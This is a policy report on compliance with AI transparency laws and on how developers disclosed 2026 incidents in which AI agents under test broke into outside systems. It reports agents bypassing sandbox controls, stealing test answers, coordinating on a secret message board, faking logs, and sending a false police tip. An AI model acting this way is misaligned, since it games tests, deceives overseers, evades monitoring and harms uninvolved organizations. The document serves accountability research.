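The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little to gain from a very high one. This fits the economic theory that companies disclose more when customers reward them for it.

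### Counts of legally required documents

No one appears to have published a count of how many transparency reports comply with SB 53. Anyone could check in a few minutes whether a report contains the seven basic items, such as the release date and the supported languages. But California has no register of frontier developers, so a researcher couldn't be sure they had found every company that had to publish a report. They would also struggle to tell whether a large developer had summarized all its assessments of catastrophic risk, because outsiders don't know which assessments it carried out.

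The closest substitute, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), covers only one subject. A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working through a problem, and developers can monitor it for signs of misbehavior. The audit examined recent system cards and research from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and graded each company's disclosures on five indicators as full, partial or absent. A company could get a partial grade for reporting on only one method, for example, or for disclosing the information in a research paper instead of a system card.

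The audit singled out OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It was the first document published with a standard model release to report how much reading the chain of thought improves monitoring. SB 53 doesn't specifically require developers to report this, so omitting it doesn't necessarily break the law.

There also appears to be no count for AB 2013, California's law on training data. A full count would have to include a large and unknown number of small developers. Shen and colleagues instead describe what a few major companies posted. OpenAI published a short document that mentions public data, synthetic data, and data from partners, users and human trainers. Google published a similarly brief statement that covers all its generative AI services, from Search to YouTube, and acknowledges that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the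 most detail and tried to address every item in the law. xAI sued to block the law.

All three companies published a document, so a simple count would not show that Anthropic's is much more informative than the others. Shen and colleagues found that even the best of the three was too general to protect personal data or copyright.

The summaries of training content that the EU requires are easier to study because the Commission provides a standard template. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, looked for summaries in January 2026, five months after the duty began for new models. They found four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the company Bria AI. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv that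 they were still working out what the rules required.

Providers of older models have until August 2027 to publish a summary, so a missing one was not always a violation. But Blankvoort and colleagues note that many major providers had released updated models since the template came out. The researchers also had trouble finding summaries and may have missed some, because companies can post them in various places.

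To grade the documents, they broke the template into 242 small checks, such as whether the provider had given its name and whether a list of data sources was complete. They gave more weight to the important checks and converted the results into two grades:

| Summary | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | B+ | A |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | B+ | B+ |
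| Bielik v3 (SpeakLeash) | B+ | C+ |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | D | F |

Microsoft had not labelled its document as the required summary, but the researchers included it because it closely resembled the template. In answer to the question about public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. Because Microsoft released Phi-4 in December 2024, it doesn't yet have to publish a summary, so the low grades don't show a breach.

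A company can fill in the template well and earn a high grade without telling readers much. Bria earned good marks partly because it reported training only on licensed data, for which the template requires relatively little detail.

By early August 2026, when enforcement began, AIAL's count had risen to 39. The approach of enforcement may well have caused much of this increase, but companies had also released more models by then and had more time to learn how to fill in the template.

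### Changes that developers don't announce

Large developers in California must follow their published safety frameworks, but they can rewrite them. If a developer drops a commitment without mentioning it, an auditor who reads only the current version won't know the commitment existed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often developers do this.

Zhu collected public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and each company's own account of its changes, such as a changelog or blog post. Seven of the developers had published at least two versions, and Zhu traced 710 commitments across the resulting 12 pairs of consecutive versions.

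A change counted as material if it altered who had to act, when, how broadly or how firmly, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Replacing "must" with "may" is an example. Zhu then asked what someone would learn from the company's account alone, and put each material change into one of three categories:

- **Announced:** the account identifies the change and its direction.
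- **Partially announced:** the account mentions the commitment, or the general type of commitment, but not how it changed.
- **Silent:** the account doesn't identify the change at all.

The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient version:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

If a company made ten material changes, announced four, partially announced three and left out three, its strict rate would be 60% and its lenient rate 30%.

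The real figures are very close to this. Eight of the 12 revisions came with an account. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which companies announced 140, partially announced 134 and left out 118. The strict rate was therefore 64% and the lenient rate 30%.

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, version 1 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
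| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |

xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of them, so Zhu left them out of the rates. Leaving them out makes the industry look somewhat better than it is. If xAI's 88 material changes were counted as silent, the strict rate would be 71% and the lenient rate 43%.

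Some of the unannounced changes are significant. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that accelerates research originally gave the example of doubling the 2020 to 2024 pace. The new version refers only to "historical rates", while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had promised to continue giving outside researchers and governments access to its models. The next version left this to OpenAI's discretion, and none of the 12 items in its changelog mentioned the change.

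Companies were less open about loosening commitments than about tightening them. Under the strict definition, 70% of weakenings (including commitments removed or moved to another document) were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The gap appeared in seven of the eight revisions. A standard statistical test gives about a 2% probability of a gap this large arising by chance, but it wrongly treats changes in the same revision as independent.

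Zhu also found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them. That figure excludes 173 new commitments that companies added. With those included, about 48% of all material changes weakened a commitment, so the figures don't establish that the frameworks became weaker overall.

Zhu makes no claim about motive, and the omissions may not be deliberate. An employee writing a changelog might describe the new policies the company is proud of and overlook small edits elsewhere.

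Failing to mention a change isn't necessarily illegal. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its reasons for a material modification, but not a list of every altered commitment, so a general explanation that leaves most of the individual changes unidentified could satisfy it. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before the act took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to tell whether the act made a difference.

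A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, largely solves the problem of undisclosed changes. Anthropic published redlines for five of its revisions. Zhu examined one of these in detail and found that it showed all five material changes. Judged by the accompanying prose accounts alone, two of those changes were silent, or undisclosed, under the strict definition. Anthropic did not publish a redline for its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0, and its account of that revision did not mention that the company had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might require stronger safeguards.

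The study's main weakness is that a language model did much of the coding. A version of Claude made the first pass through all 710 commitments. Zhu reviewed 244 of them individually, spot-checked the rest, and later re-examined the disputed cases. The reliability checks also used Claude models. No other person coded the changes independently, and Zhu had written the coding rules and knew the hypothesis.

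Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and which weakened a commitment, but less closely on whether the company had announced them. Agreement on announcements was about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced. They affect the strict rate only modestly, since the two models' coding of the sample gives 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%.

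The lenient rate depends on the distinction between partially announced and silent changes. Late in the process, Zhu moved 84 of the 392 changes, more than a fifth, from silent to partially announced. The two models later agreed with the final version of this distinction 94% of the time, but the 30% figure evidently depends a good deal on how generously one reads a vague announcement.

Anthropic makes Claude, and its framework accounts for 165 of the 392 changes. Its strict rates of 56% and 67% are close to the average, so the models' coding shows no obvious bias toward Anthropic. Coding by humans or by another company's models would still be a better check.

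### Looking for evidence after an incident

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) started with incidents instead of published policies. They selected 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database and used software to search the reports on each one for signs that the company had followed the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law (GDPR) or a voluntary American framework for managing AI risk. For example, they counted words about notifying an authority as evidence that the company had notified one.

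In 77.1% of the incidents, there was no evidence of the continuous monitoring that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Of the incidents where the Act's duty to report serious incidents was relevant, 82.9% showed no evidence of a report.

These rates don't measure law-breaking, because missing public evidence could mean either that a company failed to act or that nobody published what it did, as Mumtaz and colleagues warn. A hospital might monitor its diagnostic software every day and promptly report a failure to the regulator, but if the news stories didn't mention this, the researchers' software would find no evidence of either.

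The study treats this uncertainty inconsistently. It classifies 92.2% of the 219 incidents covered by the GDPR as having insufficient evidence, but describes the 77.1% without evidence of monitoring as "non-compliance". Some of the incidents also happened years before the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, so the companies involved could not have violated it.

Of the 24 incidents that companies discovered through their own monitoring, the study rated 87.5% as fully or partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring rule, compared with 5.3% of the incidents that outsiders discovered. Mumtaz and colleagues caution that 24 is a small sample and that companies with good monitoring may be better run in general. A more basic problem is that they judged compliance partly by how an incident was discovered, so the scoring method itself produces part of the gap.

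The study is much better evidence of how little the public can learn about a company's monitoring from news coverage.

### Whether the text is true

A document can get full marks in these audits even if it is false. Suppose a developer reports in a system card that a model tried to disable its monitoring in 2% of tests, when the real figure was 20%. The Foundation Model Transparency Index would still give the developer credit for publishing a risk evaluation. Zhu's method wouldn't detect the error either, because it compares a company's promises with its earlier ones.

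Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer's report may be hard to verify, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead. This seems somewhat optimistic, since companies have the most to lose from disclosing their worst results. But they may prefer to omit an awkward detail rather than lie about it, because a short summary can often leave it out lawfully.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tests how much access to a model an auditor needs to check a claim about it. One experiment simulated a developer that cheats by answering an auditor's question with the model's response to a different question. A small neural network was used as the auditor to detect the substitution. Its success depended more on how much of the model's internal workings it could see than on how many questions it could ask or how much computing power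 it had. The models tested were small classifiers, so the result may not carry over to frontier systems. But even the auditor with the least access could question the model, which someone reading a document about an unreleased model can't do.

Companies have begun to allow some access of this kind. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models. METR used this access for the first multi-company assessment of the risks of internal deployment.

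The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach had much tighter limits, according to Goyal and colleagues. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, working on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

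## What the incidents of 2026 show about reporting

Several incidents that became public in 2026 let outsiders compare what companies disclosed, and when, with what happened. In most of them, an AI agent affected another organization's systems while the agent's developer was testing it.

### Who disclosed what, and when

Three of the cases involved OpenAI. In May its agents took over a little-known German wiki and used it as a message board. In June an agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal with statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. In July agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers.

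Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during hacking exercises it had told them were simulations. It later found a fourth such case. In October it disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website and that a model had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Google confirmed a case of its own after a press report.

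Many of the dates below come from the companies, mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach and from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* takes most of its Medicare dates from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. The dates for the police tip come from the Philadelphia police, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

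| Incident | Occurred | Developer detected it | Victim told | Government told | Published | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 19 July; link to the victim found 20 July | 20 July, but it already knew | By the victim, before 20 July; by OpenAI, date unknown | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI | Victim |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September | 23 September | Australia's prime minister |
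| German wiki (OpenAI) | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 4 September | Press |
| Three organizations (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | 27 July, for the two it could reach | Unknown | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Fourth break-in (Anthropic) | January | August | Unknown | Unknown | September | Anthropic |
| Visa forms (Anthropic) | May and August | Late September | By 9 October | By 9 October | 9 October | Anthropic |
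| False police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 7 October | 9 October | Anthropic and the police, on the same day |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 26 August | Apparently Meta |
| Google | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Press |

These dates give the following delays. Where only the month is known, the delay is a range, with the low end calculated using the month's last day and the high end using its first. Time zones could shift some of the counts by a day.

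| Incident | Event to detection | Detection to telling the victim | Event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 days | 1 day | 5 days (victim), 10 days (OpenAI) |
| Medicare portal | At most 54 days | At least 29 days | 96 days |
| German wiki | Unknown | Unknown | 96 to 126 days |
| Three organizations, earliest case | 85 to 114 days | 3 days | 91 to 120 days |
| Fourth break-in | 182 to 242 days | Unknown | At least 213 days |
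| Visa forms, first applications | About 4 months | Unknown | 131 to 161 days |
| False police tip | 72 days | 9 days | 83 days |

### Most of the delay came before detection

In most of the cases with known dates, the longest part of the delay was the time the developer took to notice the incident. The Philadelphia police said the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the false tip was unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip, and the police heard about it after 81.

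A legal deadline that runs from discovery, as California's does, would affect only the figures in the second column, not this part of the delay. If California's 15-day limit had applied to notices to victims, Anthropic would have met it for the police tip and for the two organizations it reached in July. OpenAI would have missed it by at least two weeks in the Medicare case.

The Hugging Face figures depend on what counts as detection. OpenAI dates its discovery to an alert on 19 July, but staff had seen related behavior earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff investigating another alert traced it to the same hacking test and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken over an internal server, and they shut it down. Hacking tests resumed two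 days later, and on 8 July agents were reaching the internet again.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about its agents 55 days after 26 May, though counting from that date is somewhat unfair because the July breach hadn't happened yet. The earlier events were the kind of warnings that near-miss reporting is supposed to collect. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response, and says the leaders responsible for incident response did not then grasp the significance of the message board.

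In the Medicare case, the government also took time to respond. OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. The email arrived at 2:42 am, and staff read it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact, and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September, nine days after the email.

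The victim also had reasons to delay publication. Information Age's documents show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The agency's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Whether OpenAI agreed is unclear, but the request may partly explain its silence in the last few days before Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke.

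### How the firms explained the delays

OpenAI attributed its delay in reporting the Medicare breach to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to an Australian parliamentary inquiry. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying, "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He said the company would now notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly.

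The warning email that OpenAI eventually sent was short, and the company could have sent a provisional version in August. Its security team found the breach while reviewing billions of test and training runs. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the review covered about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than $500,000 a day. That scale helps explain why the investigation was slow, but it is a weaker explanation for the delay in warning.

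Anthropic's July disclosure shows that prompt reporting can lead a company to claim too much. The company started its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and published its findings a week later. It described the three break-ins as closer to an operational failure than to misaligned models, on the grounds that the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic partly withdrew this account. A fuller analysis found that the models had acted recklessly and that their reasoning had been biased toward concluding that nothing was real, despite considerable evidence to the contrary. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed, and that its first analysis had been limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents promptly.

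The quick search had also missed a set of transcripts, including those of the January break-in. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

Anthropic's first report was nevertheless useful. Within days, it gave the victims the information they most needed, and the later correction mainly concerned why the models had acted as they did. This suggests asking for facts about the event early and an explanation later, as Europe's Code of Practice does.

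### How much credit the firms deserve

The companies deserve credit for some of these disclosures. According to Anthropic, neither of the two organizations it reached in July had noticed the intrusion. If Anthropic had said nothing, the public would probably never have heard of it. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) quotes Irregular, the testing partner involved, as welcoming the company's "collaboration and transparency". Anthropic has also released a transcript of one of the attacks so that other researchers can check its analysis.

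Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might have stayed undiscovered without OpenAI's email. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of cybersecurity incidents involving its agents.

OpenAI's disclosure in the Hugging Face case was less voluntary. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote in a letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. By the time the two companies compared findings on 20 July, Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, so they would probably have identified OpenAI without its help. Still, OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement on 21 July rather than wait for Hugging Face to name it.

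OpenAI was slower to disclose the German wiki incident, which it confirmed only after an outside report of 4 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Anthropic also had an incident that an outsider reported first. It occurred while the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing the Mythos 5 model, and the institute disclosed it.

One disclosure can prompt another. Anthropic began its July review because of OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI found the Australian breaches during a review that followed the Hugging Face attack. Without Hugging Face's blog post of 16 July, several of the other cases might still be unknown.

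### What outside investigators added

The public learned about the Hugging Face breach in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed it | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An AI agent had breached its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its models were responsible, and it had been testing them at the time |
| 28 July | OpenAI | The agents had used accounts on four other services |
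| By 29 July | Hugging Face | A detailed timeline of the attack |
| 5 August | OpenAI | The agents had coordinated on a secret message board |
| 26 August | OpenAI | Staff had seen related activity since May, and agents had also breached OpenAI's own systems |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research | How the agents collaborated, and that they had faked some of their logs |

The first announcement by OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the alert on 19 July, but the announcement gave no indication that staff had seen warning signs for weeks. The Record noted that OpenAI also didn't disclose what data the agents had accessed or how long they had access before anyone noticed. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that a week later the victim was still giving much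 more detail than the company responsible.

Journalists reported some of the warning signs before OpenAI did. The 3 August letter from the attorneys general cites press reports that an agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's constraints, and that monitoring had been disconnected in earlier tests. OpenAI gave its own account of the earlier events three weeks later.

OpenAI let two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, study the agents' behavior. Their analysis is 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's technical report, according to Fortune (2026). They found that around 1,200 agents had discovered the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

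OpenAI restricted the subject of the investigation as well as the researchers' time and access. Fortune reports that the company asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local says the period was 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes the signals in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and responded. Their remit therefore excluded what the company knew and when, which are the most important questions about reporting. Most of the public evidence on those questions comes from OpenAI.

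Anthropic gave METR broader terms for a review of its four break-ins. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks and the two sides can extend it. Before the review had properly begun, Anthropic found the overlooked transcripts while gathering material for METR, and through them discovered the January incident.

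### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

Only California's incident law was in force in July. Arnold and Llerena applied its definition of a critical safety incident and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the breach. Because the breach caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, only the deception category could apply, and the evidence on its six elements is mixed.

- **A frontier model.** Arnold and Llerena describe both models as frontier models, which is probably right. But OpenAI describes the main one as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, and that doesn't tell outsiders whether either passed 10^26 operations.
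- **Deceptive techniques.** The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. Arnold and Llerena think this may count as deception, but one could also argue that the agents simply used every means they had. In July the public didn't know whether they had tried to hide their actions. The later finding about faked logs makes this element considerably stronger.
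- **Against the developer.** OpenAI ran the test and kept the logs, so stolen answers and false entries would both have misled it.
- **To subvert controls or monitoring.** The agents bypassed OpenAI's controls on internet access. The company could reply that they only wanted to pass the test and that bypassing the controls was a means to that end. It is unclear whether the law requires more.
- **Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior.** KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the law as excluding the kind of test that OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading seems closer to the text. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking in a controlled environment, not deception or an attack on a real company.
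- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena point out that the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, and that most improvements in AI models raise their potential to do harm to some extent. A regulator could answer with OpenAI's own description of the breach as "an unprecedented cyber incident". Even so, better hacking by AI agents doesn't automatically mean a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

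California's government took the narrower view. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". In the quoted remarks, neither official said which requirement the breach failed to meet.

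Snow spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood published their findings, so the public evidence of deception was weaker then. His opinion doesn't bind a court or the state's attorney general, who has opened an investigation. Senator Scott Wiener believes SB 1047, his earlier bill, would have covered the breach.

The other incidents fit the definition less well. Anthropic reports that its models never tried to conceal evidence of the four break-ins. The false tip was meant for the police and did not deceive Anthropic. There is no public evidence that the agent in the Medicare case deceived OpenAI. Mission Local concludes that SB 53 did not cover the German wiki or the cases at Anthropic and Meta either.

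On this reading, California's reporting rule didn't apply to these incidents, so companies that waited weeks or months to disclose them neither evaded the rule nor arranged their conduct to avoid it. The federal guidance of October 2026 uses a much broader term, "control incident", which includes events that affect nobody outside the developer. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like one, but the guidance is voluntary, and the agencies published it after Anthropic had disclosed the applications.

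### Reports to the European Union

There is no clear public evidence that any developer reported one of these incidents to the EU's AI Office, but such reports are confidential, so a developer may have filed one. According to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the Hugging Face breach. KQED does not identify those authorities.

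It is also uncertain whether the companies had to report. If the Code of Practice's five-day rule for serious cybersecurity breaches applied, a report would have been due on 25 July, five days after OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face. But the AI Act may not cover the main model in the breach, because it was an internal prototype. OpenAI could not make that argument about the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale.

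The takeover of an obscure German wiki has the most obvious connection to Europe, but it may not have done enough harm to count as a serious incident under the AI Act.

### The incidents that nobody has heard of

These cases can't show what share of incidents developers report, because nobody knows how many incidents happened. Ten disclosed incidents would be 83% of the total if 12 had happened, but 5% if 200 had.

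The list is incomplete. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations, and the public can name only a few of them. There may have been fewer than 100 incidents, because one incident can affect several organizations, as the Hugging Face breach did. KQED warned in July that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others did not prove that they had nothing to disclose, and by 26 August Meta had disclosed a case.

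Anthropic and OpenAI have the most entries in the table, but both have described very large searches of their own records, so the count doesn't show that their models behave worse than other companies' models.

In its July review, Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of the 141,006 test runs it examined, or about one in 23,500. This rate measures how often its models broke in during those tests, not how often the company reports what its models do. It also applies only to hacking exercises, some of which Anthropic had wrongly believed were cut off from the internet.

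The table probably understates the true delays because of a similar bias. It includes an incident only after someone has found and disclosed it, so the slowest discoveries are underrepresented. If an agent broke into a company in August 2026 and nobody notices for a year, that case will not appear before August 2027.

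## Disputed compliance and enforcement

By the end of November 2026, no court or regulator appeared to have found that a frontier AI developer broke a disclosure law, and none had announced a fine for it. But critics had accused several developers of breaking these laws or their own promises, and authorities in the United States and Europe had started to ask questions.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

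OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first OpenAI model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the Preparedness Framework, the company's published safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so OpenAI's previously voluntary commitment was now enforceable.

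The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's new AI safety law. The framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

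OpenAI replied that a model needs the safeguards only if it has high cyber risk "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it released with GPT-5.3-Codex. It also said that the model had not shown such autonomy in tests, and that OpenAI's internal experts agreed.

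OpenAI's defense therefore depends on both its reading of the framework and its assessment of the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework didn't look ambiguous to him. OpenAI acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

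OpenAI had already clashed with its critics in 2025, when it subpoenaed the Midas Project and Calvin, whose organization, Encode, helped draft SB 53. It demanded, among other things, their communications with lawmakers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Calvin called this intimidation, while OpenAI said it was gathering evidence for its legal dispute with Elon Musk.

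OpenAI's case is weakest on timing, because it clarified the clause only when it released a model without the safeguards. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it had always read the clause that way. If the clarification materially changed the framework, SB 53 also required OpenAI to publish the new version, with its reasons, within 30 days. The act's exception for good-faith mistakes may not help OpenAI, because it covers false statements and not the separate duty to follow the framework.

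Drafts of the framework and internal messages from before the release could settle how OpenAI's staff understood the clause. The attorney general could demand them, but in February his office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. There has been no public sign of action over the release since, and the accusation remains unproven. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets companies choose their own safety plans and change them as needed. That freedom also gives companies a reason to write vague plans, which are harder to break.

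### Late model cards in 2025

Before 2026, a company that published a safety document late usually broke no law. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later, although it had promised the US government in 2023 to report its systems' capabilities and limitations. Google attributed the delay to the March version being experimental.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card and published one about six weeks later. It had signed the Seoul commitments, which called for a safety framework but not a card for each model, so it is less clear that xAI broke a promise.

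A large developer that did the same in California today could face a penalty under SB 53 for a late transparency report. Calling the release experimental probably wouldn't help, because the act's exemption covers giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it, and most people use a public chatbot for their own tasks.

### xAI's lawsuit against AB 2013

xAI sued to stop California from enforcing AB 2013, the law that requires summaries of training data. In early March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend enforcement against the company while the case continues. He didn't decide whether the law is constitutional. As Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* explains, he held only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

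xAI argued, among other things, that its datasets are trade secrets, so forcing it to describe them publicly would take its property without compensation. Bernal accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims "generalized" and "abstract", because the company hadn't shown how its own datasets differed from its competitors'. OpenAI and Anthropic had also already published summaries, which weakened xAI's case. But OpenAI's was short and general, so publishing it doesn't prove that a detailed summary would be harmless. xAI may have a stronger argument about older systems, because AB 2013 covers systems released since 2022, including some whose developers chose the data before they knew they would have to describe it.

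xAI also argued that the law violates its freedom of speech by forcing it to publish. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the ruling on this point. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, which governments can regulate more easily, and reasoned that customers could use them to choose between models. xAI had claimed that California was trying to influence the views its models express, but he found nothing in the law's text to support this. The company also told the court that consumers don't care about training data, according to Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, an opinion piece that supports the law.

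xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. In the meantime, California can enforce the law against xAI.

The appeal over AB 2013 could also affect SB 53, which requires companies to publish frameworks and transparency reports. A broad free-speech ruling for xAI would probably lead to a challenge to those requirements. A ruling based on trade secrets would be less of a threat, because SB 53 allows developers to redact them.

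AB 2013 has no enforcement clause of its own, so even if California wins, the attorney general would have to enforce it by suing under the state's general law against unfair competition. He doesn't appear to have brought such a case.

### California's case against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach in September 2026. He served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company's models. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, but Bonta sued on 16 November.

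California brought two claims against OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. One is that OpenAI violated the state's unfair competition law by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing and by letting its agents into other organizations' systems. The other is that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance.

Press accounts of the complaint don't mention a claim under SB 53, which is consistent with Cal OES's view that the Hugging Face breach fell below the reporting threshold. However, the unfair competition law also covers "unlawful" business practices, so the state could in principle use it to argue that OpenAI broke another statute.

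Much of the case still concerns disclosure. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He also accuses the company of obstructing his inquiry. In the complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, he describes OpenAI's answers as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted communications. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times, according to Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026).

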